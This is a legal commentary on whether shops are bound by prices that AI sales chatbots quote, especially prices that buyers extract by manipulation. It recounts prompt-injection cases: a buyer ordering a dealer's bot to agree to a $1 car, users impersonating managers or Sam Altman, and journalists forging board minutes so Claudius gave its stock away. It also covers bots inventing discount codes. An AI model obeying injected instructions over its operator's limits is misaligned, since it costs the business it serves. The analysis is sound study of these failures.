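# Unilateral mistake, pricing errors and bargains obtained by manipulating automated sellers

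## What happens when a buyer talks a shop's software into a bad price?

An automated seller is software that quotes prices or concludes sales for a business without a person reviewing each sale. Online shops have used simple ones for decades, in which a web page shows a price from a list and a checkout charges it. A newer kind, the AI sales agent, uses a language model (the technology behind ChatGPT) to converse with buyers and may set terms. Both kinds can produce a pricing error, meaning a price that the seller did not intend, whatever the cause. Buyers can sometimes cause such an error by what they say to an AI sales agent. Contract law determines whether the shop must then deliver at that price, and courts developed most of the relevant rules for human clerks, letters and price tags.

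A small British business faced this problem in early 2026. Its website had a chatbot that helped visitors navigate the site and could register orders and take contact details. The owner wanted it to answer questions between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m., and he said it had done so without trouble for over six months. According to dev.ua's *A shopper in Britain convinced an AI assistant*, one customer then spent an hour talking to it. He got it to calculate percentages, then percentage discounts on a theoretical order, and pretended to be impressed by the answers. The chatbot produced a code for 25% off, and the discount had reached 80% by the end of the conversation.

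The code was made up, and the checkout rejected it. The customer placed the order anyway, for goods worth more than £8,000, paid a deposit, and typed the code into the comments, asking the shop to apply it. If £8,000 was the full price, he expected to pay about £1,600. The owner cancelled the order. The customer threatened to sue, and the owner refunded the deposit and explained that the code was not valid.

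This account rests on one anonymous post in which the owner asked a Reddit legal forum for advice. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a short legal commentary, dates the post to 6 February 2026. Neither the customer's version nor the chat log has been published, and no judgment has surfaced. The retellings disagree on whether the code appeared when the discount was 25%, as dev.ua reports, or only once it had reached 80%, as Hinojosa does. Some forum users told the owner to hire humans, while others predicted that the customer would lose in court. Hinojosa argues that businesses should generally stand behind what their chatbots promise, but considers this dispute easier because of how the customer behaved. The rejected code may matter as much as the hour of flattery, because the rejection was a warning before he paid anything.

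The best-known incident began as a joke in December 2023, when visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a Californian car dealer, noticed that its chat window ran on ChatGPT. Landymore's *Car Dealership Disturbed When Its AI Is Caught Offering Chevys for $1* reports that one of them, a software engineer, asked it for a piece of computer code and got it. His screenshots spread, and strangers joined in. In a post dated 17 December, which Gizmodo reproduced, a user named Chris Bakke announced that he had just bought a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, a large new SUV, for one dollar. According to The Decoder, Bakke had told the chatbot to agree with whatever the customer said and had given it the words to use. When he offered a dollar, the chatbot replied that this was a deal and "a legally binding offer – no takesies backsies".

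Another user, Colin Fraser, posed as a manager of the dealership and told the chatbot what deal to offer. He got the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax reduced from $18,633 to $17,300, with a luxury resort weekend and a car cover bearing his initials included. Without the extras, the discount was about 7%, which a human salesperson might well have given. The size of a discount is therefore a poor guide to whether the buyer got it by impersonation.

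The dealership's team added a safeguard, but someone got round it by posing as Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. Fullpath, which had supplied the chatbot, then shut it down on the site. Fullpath's chief executive said that most of the pranksters had failed, though "they were at it for hours". Landymore, a reporter, writes that the one-dollar offer was not legally binding, but no court had ruled on it. The evidence is also thin, since it consists of users' screenshots. When The Autopian tried the chatbot about a day after the story broke, it already declined questions unrelated to cars.

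A Toronto dealer faced a different problem in June 2026, when its chatbot offered a believable price that the customer had done nothing to cause. Here the business was buying, but the contract questions are the same. Zack Giacomelli had bought a used BMW X3 from BMW Toronto in 2023. The car was back in the workshop with expensive faults, and he asked whether the dealer would buy it back. The chatbot, texting as "Quinn from BMW Toronto", offered 27,162.79 Canadian dollars, exactly what he still owed on his loan. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* reports that Giacomelli then asked for $28,500 to see what would happen, while The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* gives that figure as $28,000. Quinn replied that the amount sounded reasonable and that the team would consider it, then added, "Let's lock in today at 3:30."

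A salesperson soon phoned to say that Quinn was a chatbot, that the offer was a mistake, and that the dealer would pay about $20,000. Giacomelli had not known he was dealing with a chatbot, and Carscoops notes that Quinn never identified itself as software. After CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, contacted the dealer, it reinstated the original offer and he accepted. *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (Edelstein, 2026) reports the sales manager's explanation that a human employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to mistake the loan balance for the dealer's price. The dealer had meant Quinn only to relay offers that people had made. It now leaves buy-back offers to human staff and says that it will tell customers when they are dealing with AI. The dispute ended through publicity, so it produced no ruling either.

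Some sellers install chatbots in order to haggle, so a shopper who gets money off from one doesn't necessarily have reason to suspect a fault. Nibble, a British start-up founded in 2020, sells such a chatbot. Its co-founder Jamie Ettedgui told 404 Media, in *AI Hell Is Begging a Chatbot for a $5 Discount*, that the idea came partly from his irritation at seeing a voucher-code box and having to hunt for a code that other people already had. Digital Commerce 360 reports that the merchant authorises how far the bot may lower the price, and shoppers have to bargain to get the full reduction. Nibble takes 2% of each sale, and by mid-2024 its customers included more than 200 sellers of jewellery, furniture and car parts.

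*To get a discount from this mattress company, you have to negotiate* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) describes a London software engineer who tried Nibble on a £940 mattress. He told it to ignore its previous instructions and let him have the mattress for £500. It declined and made a counter-offer, and he eventually paid £870. After he posted about this, other people tried to trick the bot, but Ettedgui said that none had succeeded. Some shoppers do get larger discounts. The fashion retailer Oh Polly uses Nibble, and Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *The price isn't right* quotes a shopper who got a £150 dress for £98, about a third off. A shop that uses such a bot invites buyers to bargain hard, and it may not tell them on screen how far that invitation extends.

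### Three kinds of pricing error

The oldest kind of error is a wrong figure in a price file. An employee types £10 instead of £1,000, and the software charges £10. Such software is usually deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input, so every visitor sees the same wrong price until somebody corrects it. The buyer can find this error but doesn't cause it.

A language model that has no answer to draw on may also invent a plausible price or policy. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) points out that an invented policy looks just like a real one when it comes through the company's own support channel. Its example is *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case about a chatbot that described a refund the airline did not offer. The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026) reports the same problem in chatbots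 that people ask for prices before they buy. If the chatbot belongs to someone other than the shop, the legal problem is different, because the shop itself has made no statement.

An induced error is one the buyer deliberately caused rather than merely found. The one-dollar Tahoe is a pure example.

Real incidents do not always fit one of these categories. According to the Toronto dealer, a person caused the confusion and a chatbot turned it into an offer, so by that account the error began with the dealer's own information even though a model delivered it. In the British case, the model invented the code, but only after the customer had steered it for an hour. One would need the conversation log to tell how much he induced and how much the software would have offered anyone.

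### The contract law involved

A contract normally needs an offer and an acceptance. An offer states terms and shows that its maker is ready to be bound as soon as the other side agrees. An acceptance is agreement to those terms without changes. A reply that changes them is a counter-offer, which ordinarily ends the original offer. Giacomelli's position was weak on this point because he had asked for more, which may have ended the offer of $27,162.79. A lawyer whom CBC consulted still thought it reasonable to believe that an agreement was in place, because the chatbot had set a time to lock it in.

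The lawyer was applying the objective theory, the rule that courts judge agreement by what the parties' words and conduct reasonably convey, not by what either privately intended. The form of the words hardly matters. The law firm CMS reports that in the English case of Jaevee Homes, the court found that an exchange of WhatsApp messages was a concluded contract, under which invoices for £145,896.31 were payable. Under the theory, a shop cannot escape a sale just by proving that it never wanted to sell at that price. But the theory does not always favour buyers, because what a message reasonably conveys depends on what came before it. An offer of 80% off conveys something different to a buyer who has just spent an hour extracting it than to one who did nothing to prompt it.

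A defective contract may be void, meaning it never existed in law, or voidable, meaning it stands until the wronged or mistaken party sets it aside. Setting it aside, which lawyers call rescission, returns each side to its earlier position. The difference can decide who keeps the goods if the buyer has already resold them to someone who knew nothing of the problem. The shop can generally still claim the goods if the first sale was void, but the innocent purchaser generally keeps them if the sale was only voidable and the shop had not yet set it aside.

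Prompt injection, a term from computing, is text that a language model wrongly treats as instructions from its operator, which here is the shop. The model receives the shop's instructions and the buyer's messages as a single run of text, and it has learned only imperfectly to rank the shop's part above the buyer's. Bakke's order to agree with everything and Fraser's pose as the manager both worked this way.

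### A £1,000 machine for £200

The incidents differ in too many respects to compare cleanly, so a made-up case is useful. A shop lists a machine at £1,000. Its AI sales agent has instructions to discount by no more than 10%, a limit that the buyer cannot see. After a conversation the agent sells the machine for £200, the checkout takes the money and a confirmation goes out. The owner discovers the sale the next morning, £700 below the lowest price she had authorised, and refuses to deliver. The conversation went in one of four ways:

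- (a) The buyer merely persisted. He asked for a better price again and again, and nothing he wrote was false.
- (b) The buyer lied about a rival's quote. He wrote that another shop had offered him the same machine for less, when no shop had.
- (c) The buyer sent a message posing as an instruction from the shop's manager, which told the agent to approve the price of £200.
- (d) The buyer's own AI agent did the talking, and did one of these same things.

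The machine, the price and the hidden limit are the same in all four cases, so if the law treats them differently, the reason must be how the buyer got the price or what he knew. The British customer's case is closest to (a), although he feigned his admiration, which some lawyers might consider a small deception. The lie in (b) is one people have always told in markets, and it can fool a human salesperson too. Fraser did almost exactly what (c) describes, for a far smaller discount.

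A harmless form of variant (d) has begun to happen. Radar Digital's *Chinese store calls for end to repetitive negotiations with Qwen AI* reported in November 2026 that shoppers in China were using Qwen, Alibaba's AI system, to bargain with online stores, and that one store had asked them to stop because the repeated requests were overloading its customer service agents. Nothing in the report suggests trickery. But if a buyer tells an agent to get the best price it can, and neither the buyer nor the shop's owner reads the conversation, neither may know whether the agent persisted, lied or posed as the manager.

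## How often do AI sellers give in to manipulation?

Incidents like the one-dollar Tahoe make the news because they are funny, and we rarely learn how many other attempts failed. Experiments are a better guide to how often AI sales agents give in. In the best known, Project Vend, the AI company Anthropic and the AI testing firm Andon Labs let Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

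In the spring of 2025, an Anthropic agent called Claudius, using the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. Claudius was instructed to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to its customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, reports that employees cajoled Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, and that it let many others use those discounts to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, though this was partly because it quoted prices without looking up its costs.

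One employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. These customers seem mostly to have just asked, like the buyer in case (a). Employees also tried to order sensitive items and to get instructions for making harmful substances, and Claudius refused.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave Claudius better tools. It could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as a chief executive to supervise Claudius. Anthropic's December account of this phase, also called *Project Vend* (2025), reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It refused over a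 hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. A procedure that required Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more. By the end, loss-making weeks were rare.

It is hard to tell how much of the fall in discounts came from the agent becoming harder to manipulate, because the staff had also grown tired of pressing for deals. Some tried other tricks instead. One convinced Claudius, with no evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius then announced that a human employee had been elected to the job, and the experimenters had to intervene. They had added no new defences against deliberate attacks.

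In mid-November 2025 the same kind of machine went to the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal. Joanna Stern, who looked after it, described the three-week trial in an article that To Vima also carried. The first version, on Sonnet 3.7, kept to its rules while only a handful of journalists could message it. Then nearly 70 joined. One spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a giveaway meant to last a day. The paper's head of data journalism then told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule, which he had made up, and must stop charging. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. At that point it was more than $1,000 in the red.

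After a week, the version with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash took over. For a while it turned down requests for lower prices. Then the reporter behind the Soviet story produced forged company papers, including minutes of a board meeting that had purportedly suspended Cash's powers and stopped all selling for profit. Claudius passed this on to Cash, who accepted it after the two agents discussed it, and everything was free again.

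The forged minutes are close to case (c), in which the buyer poses as the shop's manager. But the newsroom was a harsh test, because the journalists were trying to break the machine and risked nothing by lying to it. Anthropic also said the model had fewer guardrails than the public version of Claude. Stern's article doesn't count the attempts, so the trial gives no success rate. The newer version seems to have changed how much work the reporter had to do.

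Sonnet 4.5 did far better in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market that Microsoft researchers had built shortly before. AI agents shopped for restaurant meals and building contractors for customers, other agents represented the businesses, and the sellers did the manipulating. The researchers planted false awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and two strengths of prompt injection in the business descriptions that the buyers' agents read, then counted how many of three possible payments went to the cheating business. None of these tactics had much effect on Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average usually stayed below one, although the stronger injection raised Gemini's to 1.6 in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often sent all three payments to the cheating business.

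The same model resisted nearly all manipulation in Microsoft's market but gave away a shop's stock in the newsroom. The missing guardrails may be part of the reason. I suspect the difference in opponents mattered more, because Microsoft's agents met fixed passages of text, whereas the journalists could talk for days, see what failed and try something else, as a determined buyer can with a shop's chatbot.

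Andon's later shops have produced less evidence about manipulation. Fortune (2026) reports that the firm has moved on from vending machines to whole stores and cafés in which AI agents make the decisions. At Andon Market in San Francisco, an agent called Luna sets the prices, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). The goods carry no price tags, so customers have to pick up a telephone and ask Luna for each price, according to Shop! Association, a retail trade body. This seems to give them a chance to haggle. The coverage reports that the shop charges $28 for a mug and makes no profit, but it doesn't report that customers have tricked Luna. A Stockholm café run by Google's Gemini also lost money early on, which Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, attributes to setup costs and needless supplies,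 including 3,000 rubber gloves.

### What ordinary haggling achieves

Most shoppers won't forge board minutes to get a lower price. Several research groups have used simulated sales, with language models playing one or both sides, to study what happens when the buyer only bargains.

In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), Shah, Agarwal and colleagues ran 100 sales of the same house with each of four small OpenAI models. The asking price was $240,000. The seller's instructions set a secret minimum of $225,000, and the buyer could pay up to $235,000. Sellers running on three of the models often revealed their minimum early, against their instructions. With two models, the typical sale closed at the seller's minimum of $225,000, while human pairs given the same task typically settled at $230,000. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but results from four small models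 made by one company are weak evidence for that.

A broader comparison suggests the opposite about whether an agent will go below its limit, the question that matters most to a shop owner. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each seller a cost and told it never to propose or accept less. Each model played 256 negotiations, in which the seller faced three buyers at once and had seven messages to divide among them. A second test used five buyers with more varied habits. The table shows some of the results. "Margin kept" is the sale price minus the cost, divided by the list price minus the cost, so a seller that always got the list price would score 100%.

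| Seller model | Below cost, three buyers | Below cost, five buyers | Margin kept, three buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.4% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| Kimi K2.6, reasoning | 0.4% | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| Kimi K2.6, no reasoning | 7.4% | 2.7% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 3.9% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 38.3% | 45.3% | 5.5% |
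| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.9% | 16.4% | 16.2% |

Stronger models are clearly better at holding a firm limit, and so are models that reason, meaning they work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning cut Qwen3-30B's rate in the first test from 38.3% to 3.9%. But it takes time and money, so a small shop's chatbot may well run without it. GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 are no longer the newest models, and their successors may do better.

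A seller that lapses in one of 256 negotiations, or 0.4%, would still lapse about four times a day at a retailer with a thousand such hagglers daily. Zero lapses in 256 negotiations does not rule out a true rate of around 1%. The best sellers also gave up most of their margin without breaking any rule. If the £1,000 machine's lower limit of £900 stood in for cost, a seller that kept 18.1% of the margin would sell it for about £918. The owner authorised that price, so she could hardly call it an error.

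The emotions a buyer displays also affect how much a seller concedes. *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used software to develop sequences of emotions for a buyer to display, repeatedly keeping and recombining the ones that worked. These buyers saved more than emotionally neutral ones against sellers running on GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a DeepSeek model. Simple anger worked less well in *Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026), where angry buyers drew steep concessions but reached a deal in only 0.39% of their negotiations, against 28.91% for happy buyers. Both figures are low partly because in half of the negotiations the buyer's budget was too small for any deal the seller could properly accept.

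Buyers' agents can also learn to bargain. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewarded a mid-sized model for every dollar it saved. After training, it out-bargained models more than ten times its size. They blocked any offer below the seller's cost because the buyer might otherwise have learned to exploit the seller's mistakes. An agent trained the same way without such a block could end up in case (d), having found a weakness that its owner never told it to look for.

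### Why a language model gives way

Prompt injection works because the owner's rules and the customer's messages reach the model as one run of text. Labels mark which part came from whom, but the model has learned only from examples how much weight to give each part. An ordinary checkout sets its price limit in code, which nothing a customer types into the comments box can change. When the limit is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, the customer's messages can outweigh it, so some sellers enforce price limits outside the model.

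The agent usually can't check who is writing, either. If real board minutes and forged ones both arrive through the chat, it can judge them only by how plausible they look. Long conversations may also make the agent easier to manipulate, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Anthropic and Andon told Stern that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as instructions and messages piled up.

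Training adds a second weakness, because developers commonly adjust chat models toward answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer agreeable ones. Anthropic suspects that this training in helpfulness contributed to many of Claudius's mistakes, and that the agent ran its shop like "a friend who just wants to be nice". The July study by Liu and colleagues supports that explanation. When they retrained a Qwen model with rewards for profit and penalties for selling below cost, its rate of below-cost errors fell from 14.8% to zero and the margin it kept rose from 4.8% to 70%. The retraining addressed haggling, though, and they did not test the model against forged instructions.

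### Could a seller have expected this?

Under some statutes on automated contracting, it matters whether a business could reasonably have expected what its system did. A retailer that gave an AI sales agent control over prices in 2026 would find it hard to argue that it could not. The Tahoe story was more than two years old, and Anthropic had twice published accounts of its own agent's giveaways. The retail trade press had also covered the newsroom trial. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) said in April that reporters had quickly manipulated the machine, and PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) retold the story in July. The AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, also lists the trial.

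A retailer could reply that it had chosen a model that almost never sold below cost in haggling tests. That would be a fair answer if the customer had only haggled and the agent had still sold below cost. It would be a weaker answer if the customer had forged an instruction, because those tests did not cover forgery, and forgery had worked on a capable model in the newsroom trial.

The British owner whose chatbot invented a discount code has a better case. The chatbot had run for months without trouble, and he had apparently never asked it to negotiate, whereas Claudius had the job of setting prices. The owner could have learned that chatbots make things up, but he would not have learned from the shop experiments that his own might start offering discounts.

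## Is a price given by software an offer that binds the seller?

A buyer who wants the £1,000 machine for £200 must first show that he and the shop made a contract. He can point to three things, which courts treat differently: the web page where he found the machine, the message in which the AI sales agent quoted him £200, and the confirmation he received after paying.

### Invitation, offer or acceptance?

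The web page helps him least, partly because it showed a price of £1,000 and partly because English and American courts normally treat a displayed price as an invitation. The buyer makes the offer by ordering, and the shop may refuse it. In *Leonard v. Pepsico, Inc* (1999), the US District Court for the Southern District of New York illustrated the rule with a case about the United States Mint, which had advertised Statue of Liberty coins and run out. People who had sent in their order forms on time but got no coins had no claim, because neither the advertisement nor the form was an offer by the Mint that would have bound it to supply everyone who ordered.

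An advertisement can still be an offer if it leaves nothing to negotiate. The same judgment recounts a 1957 Minnesota case in which a store advertised three fur coats, worth up to $100, for $1 each, first come, first served. Morris Lefkowitz came to buy one, but the store told him that under its house rules the deal was for women only. The court held that the store had made a contract with him. Because the deal was limited to three coats, the store did not risk owing more coats than it had.

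A chatbot's quotation to one buyer seems closer to the coats case than the coins case. The New York court relied on the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an unofficial but influential summary of American law, under which an offer ordinarily needs "some language of commitment" or an invitation to act without further communication. A message that names the machine, quotes £200 and links to the checkout has both. But it is not an offer if the buyer knows, or has reason to know, that the seller wants to confirm the deal before committing itself. The messages from Quinn, the BMW dealer's chatbot, were inconsistent on this point, because Quinn said that the team would consider the price and then proposed to lock it in that afternoon.

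The British customer has a weaker case under that rule. When the checkout rejected his code, he had good reason to think that the shop had not committed itself to 80% off. By ordering anyway, he was arguably making an offer of his own, which the owner declined. He could reply that the shop took his deposit, but it did so through a checkout that had just refused the discount, so the payment is weak evidence that the shop had agreed to it.

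An automatic confirmation may be an acceptance, depending on what it conveys. In May 1986 the drug maker Lederle was about to raise the price of a vaccine to $171 a vial. A distributor, Corinthian, found out the day before and ordered 1,000 vials at $64.32 each through Lederle's computerised telephone line. Its largest order from 1985 to early 1986 had been for 100 vials. The computer gave Corinthian a tracking number for the new order. Lederle later shipped 50 vials at the old price, said this was an exception, and offered the rest at $171 with the option to cancel.

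Corinthian sued for the other 950 vials and lost. In *Corinthian Pharmaceutical v. Lederle Laboratories* (1989), the US District Court for the Southern District of Indiana held that Lederle's price lists were invitations and that Corinthian had made the first offer by ordering. The court called issuing the tracking number an "automated, ministerial act", which could not be an acceptance. Shipping the 50 vials wasn't an acceptance either, because Lederle had made clear that it was sending them as a favour.

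In *Corinthian*, Lederle's machine only logged the order, and Lederle's price lists said that all orders needed acceptance at its home office, so the case doesn't establish that computers can't accept orders. A modern checkout that charges the buyer's card and thanks him for his purchase is a much stronger sign of acceptance. In the Mint case, too, the judges expected a contract to form once the Mint had accepted the order and processed the payment.

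The sale of the £1,000 machine therefore probably has an offer and an acceptance, whichever message counts as the offer. Either the agent offered £200 and the buyer accepted by paying, or the buyer offered £200 and the shop accepted by charging him and confirming. At this stage, the shop's main way to avoid a contract is a term in its conditions that delays acceptance until dispatch.

### Would a reasonable buyer take it seriously?

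A statement in the form of an offer is not an offer if nobody could have taken it seriously. The leading American case began in a Virginia restaurant in December 1952, when W. O. Lucy bet that A. H. Zehmer would not take $50,000 for his farm. Zehmer, who testified that he was "high as a Georgia pine", wrote out an agreement to sell on the back of a restaurant bill, and he and his wife signed it. He later said that he had been bluffing to make Lucy admit he didn't have the money, and that he had whispered this to his wife.

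In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia ordered the Zehmers to go through with the sale of their farm. Lucy and Zehmer had discussed the deal for about 40 minutes, and Zehmer had rewritten the paper so that his wife could sign too. Lucy hadn't heard Zehmer whisper to her that it was a joke. The next day he arranged for his brother to take a half share, and he then hired a lawyer to check the title. The court concluded that Lucy believed he was buying the farm and had good grounds to. It added that a party's hidden meaning does matter if the other party knows it.

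*Leonard v. Pepsico, Inc* had the opposite outcome. A Pepsi commercial showed a teenager landing a Harrier fighter jet at his school, with a caption pricing the jet at 7,000,000 Pepsi Points. Customers could buy points for ten cents each, so John Leonard raised about $700,000 and sent in a cheque with his order. But the trial court held that the commercial wasn't an offer, that no reasonable person could have thought it was one, and that the alleged deal also lacked the written evidence New York law required. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit affirmed the decision in 2000 for substantially the same reasons.

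Chris Bakke's one-dollar deal for a Tahoe fails because nothing suggests that he believed he had bought a car, and such a belief would have been unreasonable anyway. Zehmer's words counted against him because he had chosen them, but Bakke told the chatbot to say that its offer was legally binding, so that statement is very weak evidence of what the dealer intended. Helms, Krieser and Wolf (2024), in *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts?*, see almost no chance that a court would enforce an agreement that a customer got by ordering a chatbot to agree with everything. The low price alone would not have defeated the deal, since the seller in Lefkowitz was also held to a price of one dollar.

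The seriousness test is much less useful against a buyer who asks for something believable. Colin Fraser's 7% discount would easily have passed it. A machine at 80% off is harder to classify, because shops clear old stock at such prices and a buyer who knew only the final price might honestly think it was a clearance price.

### Whose act is it?

Suppose the message was an offer and looked serious, but the owner never saw it and had told the agent not to go below £900. A commentary published by the University of Ottawa contrasts AI-made contracts with a ticket machine. The machine's owner makes a standing offer, on terms printed on a notice, and the customer accepts by putting in money. People who use trading bots do not know when the system will make an offer or on what terms, so the commentary describes calling them the offerors as a great fiction.

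In American law, the answer does not depend on what the owner knew. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which two persons consent to one acting on the other's behalf and under the other's control. A program can't consent, so despite its name an AI sales agent is not a legal agent. The same Restatement, as Helms and colleagues quote it, treats computer programs as the "instrumentalities" of whoever uses them. If a program malfunctions, even in a way that nobody foresaw, its user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty tool.

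The Restatement gives the example of a dog named Fidelis, whose owner has trained him to go into town with a pack and fetch beer. The shopkeeper later bills the owner. Fidelis then starts making trips on his own. The owner must pay for that beer too, because the shopkeeper "had no notice" that the owner had not ordered some of the trips.

That last condition matters a great deal for manipulated software. The shopkeeper can bill the owner because the extra trips looked the same to him as the authorised ones. If he had lured the dog in himself, he would have a poor claim. The Restatement's example doesn't cover that case, but his own conduct would have given him notice that the trips were unauthorised. A similar argument could be made against the British customer.

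Other lawyers reason from apparent authority, the power to bind a business that arises when the business leads others to reasonably believe that the power exists. Hinojosa favours this approach because a shop puts the chatbot on its own site under its own brand, and the customer cannot see what the chatbot's instructions allow. The shop can test and supervise the software, so Hinojosa thinks it should bear the cost when the software goes wrong, and that courts can require this without treating the chatbot as a legal person. Helms and colleagues are more cautious and use apparent authority only as an analogy.

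Apparent authority comes from what the business says and does, so a chatbot cannot create it just by claiming it. An order-tracking bot that offers free shipping may lack apparent authority to do so, because the shop presented the bot only as a way to track parcels. A bot that the shop advertises as a way to haggle is far more likely to have such authority. Helms and colleagues suggest that even the Tahoe dealer's chatbot might have had apparent authority to sell a car at the sticker price, depending on how the dealer had presented it.

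This reasoning fails a buyer who knows that the bot has no such power, because the power exists only to protect a reasonable belief. The made-up cases show how much turns on this:

- In (a), where the buyer merely persisted, he could not see the 10% limit. If the shop presented its agent as able to bargain, he could reasonably think that it was allowed to give way.
- In (b) he lied about a rival's quote. The lie was about the market, and he may have believed sincerely that the agent could match any price, so his objectionable conduct does not by itself defeat apparent authority.
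- In (c) he posed as the manager. People don't usually forge an approval they think is unnecessary, so the forgery is strong evidence that he knew the agent could not sell at £200 by itself.

Case (d), where the buyer's own AI did the talking, also depends on whose knowledge counts on his side.

The tool approach and apparent authority produce much the same result. The owner is responsible for what her software does in the role she gave it, including its mistakes, unless the buyer knew or should have known that something was wrong. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) instead treats agency law as a list of problems to prevent, and relies on ordinary software for much of the prevention. It favours APIs, the fixed interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. The British shop's checkout was a barrier of this kind, but the made-up shop had none, so its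 agent could complete the sale.

### How far does *Moffatt v Air Canada* go?

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page where the airline said it would not consider such claims after travel. Moffatt booked a flight out for $794.98 and, a few days later, a return flight for $845.38. An employee had told Moffatt by telephone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, apparently without discussing claims made after travel.

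Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, well within the 90 days. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that, according to Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*, handles certain claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars.

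In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the airline's chatbot as part of its website, held the airline responsible for everything on the site, and found that customers did not have to check one part of it against another. Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for itself, and called it a remarkable submission. Commentators often attribute the "separate legal entity" description to Air Canada, but it was the tribunal's paraphrase.

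The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, with interest and fees bringing the total to $812.02. (The two fares add up to $10 more than the tribunal's figure for what Moffatt paid, so the award looks slightly low.)

The tribunal found that Air Canada had made a negligent misrepresentation, which is a civil wrong separate from contract. It did not find that the chatbot had made an offer or formed a contract, although people cite the case as proof that chatbots' promises bind companies. To establish negligent misrepresentation, a claimant has to show that the business owed a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and suffered loss. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and it relied on its contract terms without producing them. The decision is a weak precedent because a small-claims tribunal made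 it on that limited evidence.

Moffatt's honesty matters more here. He asked a plain question, believed the answer and spent money because of it. The buyer of the £1,000 machine has lost little if the shop promptly returns his £200, unless he gave up another deal because of the quotation. The British customer got his deposit back too. A misrepresentation claim would normally get a buyer compensation for what he lost by believing a statement, but it wouldn't by itself entitle him to the goods at the price stated. A buyer who forged the manager's approval would fail at an earlier step, because he could hardly have reasonably relied on a message he had faked.

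A German court has since also held a company responsible for its chatbot's statements. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a ruling by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm against Aesthetify, whose chatbot had allegedly told consumers that the two doctors running the company were specialists in aesthetic medicine or plastic surgery. A consumer organisation sued under German unfair competition law. The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party and prohibited the false claims, but allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper sees signs that courts are in effect making companies strictly liable for what their chatbots tell customers. *Moffatt* does not fit that description, because the tribunal found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care. Neither ruling involved a buyer who had caused the false statement.

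England may get its own guidance. In January 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes non-binding statements on English law and new technology, began consulting on a draft statement about liability for harm caused by AI. Young (2026), in *When chatbots mislead*, explains that the draft considers what claims a person harmed by AI might have, and against whom. Young adds that misrepresentation in English law requires a false statement by a party or its agent, which is hard to apply when software made the statement. Resolving this difficulty would help customers like Moffatt, but it would do less for a disappointed bargain hunter who got a full refund and whose complaint is that he did not get the machine.

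### Does it matter that a language model has no intentions?

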